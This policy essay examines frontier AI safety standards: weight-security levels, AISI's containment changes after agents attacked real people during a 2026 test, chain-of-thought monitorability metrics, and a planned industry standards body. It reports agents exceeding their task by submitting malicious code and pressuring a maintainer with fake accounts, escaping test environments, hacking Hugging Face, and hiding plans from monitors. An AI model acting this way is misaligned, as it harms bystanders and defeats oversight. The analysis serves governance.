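Two sample frameworks by METR show how this changed what a company might write. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, based mainly on the third draft, committed an imaginary developer to SL3 and to "SL4+" before it developed a model that could substantially automate AI research, though it stated that the SL4+ measures "have not yet been developed". In the summary of a version for the final Code, METR (2025) wrote only that security measures must be robust and "designed to protect against threat actors".

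The final Code requires companies to defend against at least much the same attackers as SL3 does, so the practical requirement may not have fallen far. But companies are now harder to compare because each sets its own security goal. The drafters may also have been wise not to give legal weight to a scale that RAND said was not a standard. They could have kept both advantages by letting companies choose their own measures while requiring them to report the nearest RAND level.

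The final Code also exempts a model from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one. The exemption makes sense, since a thief would gain little, but it means a company's security duties can lapse because a competitor released the weights of a better model.

### Requiring one level and preparing for the next

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first tell the government how they protect their weights, and that the protections become stricter and more codified as models become more dangerous. RAND's levels would define the steps. A regulator could require SL3 today and SL4 for any model that can automate much of AI research. It could also publish a draft of SL5 so that companies know what may come next.

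Publishing the higher level early matters most for protections that are expensive to add later. Suppose shielding a new data centre against electronic eavesdropping adds $50 million to its cost, while rebuilding it later would cost $300 million. If there is a one in five chance that the company will need the shielding, waiting costs $60 million on average, so it is cheaper to install the shielding now. These invented figures leave out the risk of theft during the rebuilding. The same reasoning would not justify buying software early if the company could install it in a week.

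This is less strict than a technology-forcing rule with a fixed deadline. The regulator would not penalise a company for missing a level that nobody can reach, and could revise the draft as the technology improved. But companies can easily ignore a target without a date or a trigger. The regulator could make the target firmer by requiring evidence of preparation, such as a suitable site or a contract with a chipmaker, before a company trains a model likely to need the higher level.

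### Can anyone test the top level?

RAND words its definitions more cautiously at higher security levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority state operations. Auditors could not directly confirm even this hedged claim, because they cannot arrange for a hostile state to attack the system.

An exercise with hired attackers is the closest substitute. If they reach the weights, the company has clearly failed, but a failed attack is weaker evidence that the weights are secure. After ten independent failed attempts, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as one in four, at 95 per cent confidence. Supporting a limit of 5 per cent would take 59 failed attempts, which could cost $59 billion if each one matched the attacker in the SL5 draft. Real exercises are far smaller, and the testers lack the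 secret methods that make a state dangerous. The lower levels are easier to test because a company can hire people as skilled as the criminals it fears.

A company that reports no thefts may have failed to notice one, so a clean record is also weak evidence of security. RAND notes that most advanced attackers remain undiscovered for years, and several national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public.

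Auditors can check a list of measures much more easily. Some measures in the SL5 draft are precise, such as a five-minute response to alarms in areas where sensitive material is left out. The limit on outgoing data is better still, because an auditor can measure it and calculate how long a theft would take. But some of RAND's experts thought such limits ineffective or too damaging to legitimate use, and the experts disagreed about which measures contributed most to security. Meeting every item on the list would show that a company had done what a group of specialists recommended, much as a DO-178 audit does for aircraft software.

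The American rules for intelligence facilities rely on a government authority to approve each building, while the SL5 draft gives that role to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. A standard that customers or regulators are meant to trust would need an approver independent of the company.

### A similar scale for how models behave

RAND has also applied its approach to the ideas behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to steal these ideas and proposes five levels of protection. Ideas are harder to protect than weights because a spy can pick them up in a brief conversation. But the potential attackers are the same, so RAND could reuse its five classes of attacker.

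Resistance to misuse could probably have a scale of this kind too. The lowest level might require a model's safeguards to withstand an evening of attacks by an amateur, and a higher level might require them to withstand a month of attacks by a professional team. Testers could reproduce both kinds of attack, and companies already pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks.

If a model had hidden objectives, the model itself would be the attacker, and there is no agreed way to rank models by how well they could deceive their developers. RAND found real examples of the vast majority of its 38 attack methods, but researchers have far fewer examples of models pursuing concealed goals and can't say which defences would have stopped those models.

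Containment is more promising because it doesn't require anyone to know the model's goals. A standard could assume that the model is hostile and set the level of protection according to its capabilities. METR's first sample framework moves towards this by setting a threshold at which a model could undermine human control while evading detection. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat and expect many defences against spies to work against it too. Their first draft contains no measures specifically for this threat, but they expect to address it more directly in later versions.

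The ways AI agents escaped from test environments in 2026 could be the first entries in a list of escape methods. A committee could use such incidents to write the lower levels of a containment scale, and test those levels by asking a capable model to escape. That test would have the same weakness as a break-in exercise, since a model concealing its abilities might not try its best.

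## The UK AI Security Institute's proposed practices for new risks

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was measuring the cyberattack skills of AI agents when some of them began acting against real people. The incident showed AISI how hard containment is. In October it published a paper on the practices that frontier developers now need, and in December it warned that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. The warning suggests a need for standards that require companies to preserve the ability to monitor their models, whereas earlier safety standards rarely had to protect a useful property that models already had.

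### The July test and what AISI changed

AISI gave the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents used that access to go well beyond their task, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off for the test. AISI says no harm resulted.

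The institute later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. A standard therefore shouldn't accept a model's stated views, or a warning in its instructions, as containment. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. In simulations that AISI reported in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

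AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its testing at the end of September, after tightening controls on internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing how it designs tests.

The internet controls are the easiest to turn into a requirement. A standard could require that agents in dangerous tests reach only approved addresses, and an auditor could check this by trying to reach others from inside the test environment. The result would not depend on anyone's opinion, so the clause would probably satisfy the Sixth Circuit's test of objectivity. But it would not cover everything an agent can learn inside the environment. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified the institute and one of its operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research.

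Real-time monitoring could also become a testable requirement. An auditor could insert forbidden actions into a run and time how long the monitor takes to stop them. A clause might require the monitor to stop 95 out of 100 such actions within a minute. Somebody would have to justify those numbers, though, and a model may try things the auditor didn't think of. The third change is much vaguer, because an auditor can confirm that a team reviewed the design of a test but not that the team noticed what could go wrong.

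Cutting off internet access during tests also conflicts with the EU's Code of Practice, which tells testers to draw out at least as much capability from a model as a likely attacker could. An attacker would have internet access, so testers who cut the connection may underestimate what the model can do. They could build an imitation internet, but a model might recognise that it is being tested. Whoever writes a containment standard needs to work with whoever writes the evaluation standard, or testers may be unable to comply with both.

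### Risks that arise before release

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk and oversee their models. It adds that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development.

Companies usually use a new model internally well before they sell it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it. A safety test just before the announcement would have been too late to prevent any harm from those weeks of internal use. An agent that breaks out of a training or test environment can do harm even before internal use begins.

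In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offers initial guidelines on technical safeguards, operations and investigating incidents. OpenAI would like this documentation to become a full safety case eventually, but calls that an aspiration because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes a safety case harder to support than in aviation or nuclear power.

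A standard could require the document long before anyone can write a rigorous safety case. An auditor would check that the company completed it before continuing the run and that it covered the required topics. The company might still write a poor argument for a conclusion it had already reached, as happened with the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft. The standard should therefore specify who reviews the document and whether that person can stop the run.

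### Best practice without a mandate

AISI hopes to work with companies and others to develop best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. It says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". The work follows the Prime Minister's commitment on 22 September to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency.

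AISI's director had earlier said that nobody should expect mature standards for the AI then in use while developers were looking ahead to far more disruptive technologies (Hersey, 2025, *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*). Publishing informal guidance first fits that view and resembles the IETF's use of Proposed Standards.

The institute also has little choice, because it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Even when companies are willing to cooperate, another government can interrupt its access. In September 2026 the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

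The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of British MPs, wants firmer rules. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. These include weak control over training, containment and the use of models inside companies before release, as well as the lack of any power to demand access to models or halt their deployment. The committee praises AISI but points out that it is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

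These positions are compatible, since AISI could develop the practices and Parliament could decide which to require. But if the leading companies can veto practices during development, the result will be close to a record of what they already do. AISI could reduce this risk by publishing its own view of what is needed even where companies object, along with their objections.

AISI's guidance may acquire some legal force anyway. If AISI showed that a method works, that would be good evidence of the state of the art under the EU's Code, and of what reasonable care requires in a negligence case. A company that helps AISI write a voluntary practice may therefore be shaping one of its own future legal duties, so it has reason both to take part and to argue for weaker wording.

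AISI's software might spread faster than its guidance. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's free tool for running tests on models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the industry standard with sustained government support. This would resemble the spread of TCP/IP, which people could run and improve while the OSI committees were still drafting. But a shared tool mainly makes tests comparable, and its users must still decide which tests to run and what result is good enough.

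### Keeping a property that models may lose

AISI's *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and any other evidence. Companies commonly have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and its chain of thought, the text in which many models reason step by step before acting. If an agent writes that it will delete a log to hide a mistake, the monitor can raise the alarm before the agent acts.

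Companies did not design chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons, as a safety feature, and it may not last. For *Loss of Oversight*, a report for AISI, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts and found more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. For example, future models might store memories as strings of numbers instead of text, or keep changing their own weights between sessions. Taylor and colleagues consider chain of thought the most informative signal that monitors have. Watching actions alone is enough to catch obvious harmful acts, but not subtler ones. Methods that examine a model's internal activity could eventually compensate, but most are not yet mature enough.

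In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), released on the same day as the primer, AISI reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable appear to be weakening, based on its tests of unreleased models.

A preservation requirement would oblige companies to keep such a property. It might bar a company from using a new model, even internally, if monitors catch its misbehaviour less often than they caught misbehaviour by the company's 2026 models. This outcome requirement is unusual because every company can start from a level it has already reached. It also combines features of retrospective and anticipatory standards, because it would codify an existing property in order to prevent a risk that is mostly still to come. The usual objection that standards freeze a technology is somewhat weaker here, since the aim is to freeze one property.

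Competition is the best argument for writing a rule early against models that do not reason in readable text. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the think tank IAPS, warns that companies may move to such designs because they are more efficient. As long as no leading company depends on one, no one has to give anything up to follow the rule. Once a company has built its products around such a design, it will oppose the rule, and its rivals will want to catch up. Going back would also mean training new models, and the switching costs in Choi's model suggest that companies might then stay with the worse design.

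Developers have known about the problem for some time. *Chain of Thought Monitorability (2025)*, whose authors included researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, recommended that companies consider how their development decisions affect monitorability. This is a weak process requirement because a company could consider the effect and go ahead with the decision anyway.

There is a reasonable case against a strict rule. The Frontier Model Forum recommends developing standards to measure this kind of monitorability, but it also notes that monitorability may conflict with other safety methods, such as process supervision, which rewards a model for good reasoning as well as good answers. Process supervision may improve behaviour, but it involves training the chain of thought, which can make the text a less accurate record of the model's reasoning. If research showed that the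 benefits outweighed this loss of accuracy, a rule that protected the chain of thought without exception would make models less safe.

The rule could exempt a company that shows it can oversee the new model equally well by other means. That seems better than a ban or no rule, but it requires a good way to measure oversight. Repealing the rule later could also penalise the companies that had spent the most on complying, as the D.C. Circuit feared would happen to Ford.

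### The difficulty of measuring monitorability

AISI's two December publications define the term slightly differently. The primer's definition covers whether people can tell that a system is working as intended, while the companion piece's definition covers how far monitors can catch a particular system. A standard would have to choose between them, and the second is easier to test but covers less.

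*Monitoring Monitorability* proposes a metric and three types of test. In the first, testers change something in a task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought that the change affected the answer. The second checks whether the chain of thought includes steps the model must have taken to solve the problem. The third uses tasks whose results show whether the model misbehaved, and checks whether a monitor could have learned this from the model's reasoning. The researchers found that frontier models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable, and that reading the chain of thought worked better than watching actions alone.

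The result depends on the monitor as well as the model. Suppose a model carries out a secret harmful task in each of 100 runs. A monitor catches 55 when it sees only the model's actions and 85 when it can also read the model's reasoning. A year later, the company repeats the test on its new model. With access to the reasoning, the old monitor catches only 60, but a newer one catches 80.

The new model is much harder to read, but a better monitor has made up most of the difference, so the company could truthfully report that its oversight had slipped by just five points. That may not happen next time. A standard should require both the old monitor's score, which shows how the model has changed, and the new monitor's score, which shows how much protection the company has now. Both scores need a limit on false alarms, since a monitor that flagged every run would catch all 100.

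Small declines are hard to detect. In this example, the drop from 85 to 80 could easily be due to chance. Testers would need about 900 runs per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real drop of that size at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Small declines also add up. If a rule allowed each model to score up to three points below the one before, a company's scores could fall 30 points over ten releases without breaking the rule. Models should therefore be compared with a baseline from a fixed date, as OpenAI does when it compares its models' help with weapons to that of 2021 tools.

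*Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor, so a company could improve its score by letting its model reason at length during the test and then selling a version that reasons less. The standard would have to require the same reasoning settings in the test and the product. Testers also need to know for certain when a model has misbehaved, but they often have to rely on rough rules that mislabel some runs. A model that recognises the test may also reason more openly than it does in ordinary use.

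A more serious problem is that companies may train models to raise the score. If a company rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless to the monitor, the model may learn to leave its real plans out of its written reasoning. The score would then rise even though the model had become harder to monitor. A standard that sets a minimum score should also restrict this kind of training, or at least require companies to disclose it. An auditor could check compliance from training records.

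Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes measuring a model's design instead of its behaviour, using "opaque serial depth", which is roughly the longest chain of calculation the model can complete without writing anything readable. In a simplified example, a model that does 100 successive calculations for each word has a depth of about 100. If its developer changed the design so that it could pass its internal numbers forward 1,000 times before writing a word, the depth would be about 100,000, and the model could do far more planning without writing any of it down.

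A model can't improve this figure by behaving well during a test. Redwood wants outside evaluators to verify reports of this figure for every general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. The evaluators could do this without seeing a secret design by interviewing employees, who would also have a way to report false statements. But a low figure shows only that a model has to write out long reasoning, which could still be misleading.

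### Sorting topics by readiness

NIST's 2024 plan sorted topics for AI standards into three tiers of readiness. The international network of government AI institutes, whose ten members include Britain, the United States, Japan and the EU, takes a less formal approach. It completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the meeting in Seoul where members also discussed open questions, such as the difficulty of evaluating agents. Separating agreed practice from open questions is useful because a committee can turn an agreed method into a requirement without implying that the rest of the subject is settled.

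*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argued that AI safety institutes are well placed to help write standards because they have technical staff and government backing. It considered three possible groups of countries, two of which included China. The international network of institutes does not include China, so its guidance has less influence over Chinese developers.

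Taylor and colleagues sort by urgency rather than readiness, rating each way that oversight could decline by how likely it is before AI fully automates AI research and how much damage it would do. The two approaches can lead to opposite advice. A committee that considered only readiness would put off monitorability until the tests improved, and by then AI systems might be harder to monitor.

The table sorts the main practices discussed above by how soon a standard could require them.

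| Practice | Readiness | What a standard still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting internet access in dangerous tests | In use at AISI | Rules for tests that need realistic access |
| Monitoring agents as they work | In use at AI companies | A minimum catch rate and a limit on false alarms |
| Safety documentation before training continues | Feasible, with draft guidelines from OpenAI | An independent reviewer |
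| Verified reports on opaque serial depth | Feasible, but still a proposal | An agreed way to calculate it |
| A minimum monitorability score | Depends on research | A stable test that companies can't train for |
| Examining internal activity instead of reasoning text | Depends on research, though companies use simple versions | Evidence that it catches what the text would have revealed |

Frontier AI companies' internal monitors are also ready for outside testing. AISI reported in July 2026 that its staff had been attacking these monitors to find weaknesses. A standard could therefore make such tests routine before anyone agrees on a passing score.

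The same approach would work for monitorability. A standard could first require companies to measure it in every frontier model, including those they use only internally, and publish the results. It could add a minimum score once companies had tested several generations of models and knew how much the results vary. Companies would need to keep a working copy of a 2026 model and the monitor used to test it, because later testers may have to rerun the original comparison with better tasks.

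## The AI industry's planned standards authority

The UK AI Security Institute can propose good practice, but AI companies choose whether to adopt it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning to write common standards themselves, through a private body with the working title Standards Authority for Frontier AI. These companies know more about frontier models than almost anyone else, but they would also have to follow the rules the body set.

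### What the companies have confirmed

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a US-led organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He based the idea on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. He asked for testing that was "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous", according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). Hassabis expected the industry to supply most of the money, because the organisation would have to attract expert staff and pay for a lot of computing.

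On 15 September OpenAI said publicly that it was working with Anthropic and Google on this idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). OpenAI has also confirmed where the idea came from and that FINRA is the model. Most other details come from unnamed sources.

The name and timetable come from The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September. Its sources said the companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026) summarised the report for The Next Web in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* and noted that the outlet had not independently verified it.

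李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a longer summary on a Chinese financial news site, lists possible leaders, including two former White House technology advisers and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but adds that the group had not yet approached some of them. These details date from late September, and the companies may have changed them since. The reported launch window was still open in early December 2026.

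### What the authority would cover

According to 李, the authority would support outside testing of models before release and set rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and decide who is qualified to audit them.

Turning existing promises into specific practices is almost by definition retrospective standardisation. It could still be a large improvement, because auditors could check every company against the same list instead of its own framework. The authority could also define vague terms, for example by specifying how much help a model must give a novice to count as "meaningful" help.

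The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources. If the authority both wrote and ran the tests, it could quickly correct a test that turned out to be easy to pass, but it would also be grading the companies that pay for it.

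The authority's scope was also unsettled. It would choose the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open-source models were not expected to be in the first round, but could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough.

### FINRA without federal backing

FINRA is private, but it relies heavily on the government. American law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the business.

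The AI companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. Stan says that plan failed because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李 gives more weight to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and adds that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved.

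Without a law behind it, the authority would have trouble punishing anyone. In the hypothetical example of two rivals, dropping a costly safeguard left a company 1 better off, so a fine of more than 1 would make keeping the safeguard the better choice. The authority could write such fines into its membership contract, but a member could resign instead of paying. The fines would therefore work only if leaving were expensive, for instance because insurers or large customers insisted on membership. None of the reports sets out what enforcement powers the authority would have.

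### The Joint Commitment, clause by clause

On 29 September, five days after The Information's report, President Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text, which calls for "four layers of controls and audits" at each company. The table lists the first layer's ban on hacking separately and adds a clause on meetings.

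| Clause | Existing practice | What the clause adds |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | All twelve company frameworks that METR compared cover safeguards against misuse, and nine set capability thresholds | Little for the leading companies |
| Controls to ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways | Companies already monitor their agents | A stated result, with no exceptions |
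| An internal team to check that the controls work | Some companies have one | The same duty for all six |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Outsiders test some models before release | Checks on the company's controls as well as its models |
| An independent committee of the board | Every framework has some form of oversight | Reports from outside auditors directly to directors |
| Regular meetings to update standards | The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, already does similar work | A promise made jointly with the White House |

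The hacking clause goes furthest beyond current practice. During a safety test, a group of OpenAI agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code, so at least one signatory had failed to achieve the result it was promising. As with stolen weights, though, an absence of known incidents would be weak evidence of success.

Outside testing was more familiar. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, notes that METR had a month's access to unreleased models at four companies in the spring, and that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch. Since signing the Commitment, two of the companies have gone further. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. METR can publish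 its findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, whose publications it can delay or partly redact.

The Commitment asks auditors to judge whether controls are "operating as intended", which is a weakness because the result depends on each company's own target. For example, one company might design a monitor to catch 60 of 100 forbidden actions and catch 60, while another aims for 95 and catches 90. The first monitor is operating as intended and the second isn't, although the second is much better. Auditors need a common target to say which company is safer, and the planned authority could supply one.

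Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the signatories announced no way to enforce the Commitment. Trump called it "morally binding". Its text allows that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, and Zuckerberg called it "a start". Zuckerberg and Huang signed despite their reported opposition to the earlier draft order, which suggests that they did not expect the Commitment to burden them much.

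*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Londono was writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally prefers voluntary arrangements. Other policy groups were less satisfied. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the framework needs binding enforcement or federal oversight, and Wheeler, writing for the Brookings Institution, makes a similar argument in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*.

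Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find problems but can't by themselves change a company's behaviour. Bogen also wanted measurement standards, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, a clear division of responsibility and a duty to fix what testers find. The Commitment asks companies to fix problems but leaves each company's board to make sure this happens.

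### Why the companies are not leaving this to ISO

A formal standards body such as ISO would write the standards more impartially, but its quickest standards take 18 months. The companies hoped to have an authority running six to nine months after Hassabis's essay, but they would still have to write the standards after that.

Roberts and Ziosi's 50 interviews help explain why standards are slow to develop. They interviewed people who use standards as well as people who write them, because the writers have an interest in their own institution's role. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures. Attempts to include more people had also slowed the work, since new members arrived partway through and reopened questions that the committee had almost settled.

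Formal procedure doesn't keep companies from dominating a committee either. One interviewee contrasted well-paid industry representatives who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. ISO and IEC give each country one vote, but a multinational company can place its experts on several national committees. Forty-five countries take part in their joint AI committee, so a company with influential staff in 15 of them could sway a third of the votes. Smaller businesses and poorer countries have far less influence, and delegates from poorer countries often abstain.

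ISO and IEC have faster routes, including one that lets an outside organisation write a specification and submit it for approval. Roberts and Ziosi warn that lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to capture the result. If the planned authority used this route, its members' practices could become an international standard without the long debate that formal committees usually require.

They propose that formal bodies keep to "trailing-edge" problems while faster organisations write the "leading-edge" specifications. For example, an ISO standard might require a company to test its models for dangerous abilities, and a specification would name the tests and explain how to score them. The specifications could then change every few months without another vote at ISO.

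The planned authority could be one of those faster organisations. But whoever writes the specification largely decides how strict the standard is. If ISO required "adequate" testing and the companies decided that five tests were adequate, ISO's reputation would add credibility to a rule that the companies wrote for themselves.

### From fairness to severe risks

Roberts and Ziosi caution that their case, fairness in language models, is not meant to represent all of AI. Their findings on speed and unequal participation should still apply to severe risks, since a committee on biological weapons would use the same voting rules and take just as long to reach consensus.

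Their findings about values carry over less well. Countries disagree about what fairness is. One interviewee said a system built to follow an American rule of thumb, which compares the selection rates of different groups, would be illegal in Britain. But few governments would defend a model that helps amateurs make a pathogen. They might still disagree about how much risk to accept, or whether a model's benefits justify it, but they would be trying to prevent the same thing.

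Severe risks are probably harder to measure, because a company can examine thousands of hiring recommendations for bias, while a catastrophe may never have happened. Secrecy is also a bigger problem. An international committee can openly discuss a test for biased hiring, but a detailed test for weapons skills might help someone build a weapon. The need for secrecy favours a small body with vetted staff, though that body could use secrecy to hide a weak test.

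A regulator can also correct a biased hiring system after it has rejected some applicants unfairly, although this does not undo the harm to them. For severe risks, the division of labour would help only if the faster bodies were willing to write rules before they had a long record of failures to learn from.

### Do the authors decide the timing?

Companies that write their own rules have good reason to start from what they already do. Suppose three companies each follow ten safety practices. All three share four of them, each pair shares another two, and each company has two that neither of the others follows. If each company votes only for practices it already follows, a unanimity rule produces a standard with four practices, and majority voting produces one with ten. A board that could adopt any practice in use would have 16 to choose from. The companies would not propose a practice that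 none of them follows under any of these rules.

However, who writes a standard doesn't fully determine whether it codifies existing practice or anticipates risks. Independent experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice, yet most of its measures covered topics companies had already addressed. Companies also sometimes ask for rules on future risks. Stan reports that OpenAI has urged Washington to lead a global effort on standards for AI systems that improve themselves. A company might support such a rule because it fears the risk and wants its rivals bound too, or because the rule would cost its rivals more.

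Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, suspects the second motive. In September he accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was about "who writes them". Cohere's framework scored lowest of the twelve in the study based on risk management in other industries, so the company might struggle to meet even a reasonable standard. Gomez therefore has an interest in the outcome, as do the companies he criticised.

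If testing and auditing a model cost $20 million, that would be 0.1 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, and 10 per cent for one that takes in $200 million. A requirement to monitor every use of a model would be worse for developers who let people download their models, because they can't monitor copies run on other people's machines. Exempting small companies is a poor remedy when their models are just as dangerous. It would be better to pay for tests from a common fund to which members contribute according to their revenue.

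The case for industry authorship is mostly practical. Company staff can see the failed safeguards, near misses and internal tests that outsiders learn about late or not at all. They can also say whether a proposed requirement would work, which might have prevented some of the problems with the American truck brake rule. Companies can change a private standard without waiting for a legislature. Even four shared practices would help auditors if the alternative is no common standard.

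Those advantages justify giving companies a large part in drafting, but not the final vote. Companies can provide evidence and test a draft without controlling what the standard requires. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes create such organisations mainly to answer public concern.

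### An independent board, as in accounting

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, proposes an independent standard-setter and a body of auditors who check that each company has followed its rules. He argues that companies have already built most of what is needed. Microsoft, for example, has an office that enforces its internal AI standard, and the company has reviewed more than 1,900 cases involving sensitive uses since 2019. But companies cannot provide independent confirmation that they followed their own process. Auditors could, but Gadinis asks what they would be "inspecting against" without a written standard.

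He does not want a federal agency to write it. He says the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the president. A new AI regulator could therefore change its standards whenever the White House changed. A Treasury proposal for an AI version of FINRA, reporting to a Treasury official, would have the same problem. On this view, the planned authority may have lost less than it seems when the federal plan stalled.

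His model is accounting. In 1973 the profession's associations set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards, and they ran it among themselves for a quarter of a century. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless the committee changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it. The board's members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew their salaries from a foundation they did not control. From 2009 a group of securities regulators could veto appointments to the board, but had no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

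For AI, the same design would let companies fund the authority without choosing the people who vote, which would suit Hassabis's plan for most of the money to come from industry. The authority would also need rules about auditors. For example, an evaluator who advises it on standards should not also profit from audits under those standards.

Gadinis is less convincing when he argues that the EU's AI Act copied the companies' own system almost intact. The Code of Practice written under the Act goes well beyond common practice on independent testing. Financial accounts are also easier to audit than claims about AI safety. An accountant can check a reported payment against a bank statement, but an AI auditor has no similar record for checking a claim that a model has no hidden objectives. Even an independent board could only require auditors to search for such objectives with the best methods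 available.

The accounting club took 28 years to become independent, and did so because the SEC had something the club wanted. Nobody has yet put similar pressure on the AI companies, but some governments could. California's SB 53 already requires companies to explain how they approach "industry-consensus best practices", a phrase that would probably cover the authority's standards. The state could amend the law so that those standards count only if the people who vote on them have no ties to the companies. The European Commission could apply the same condition before accepting the standards as evidence of the state of the art.
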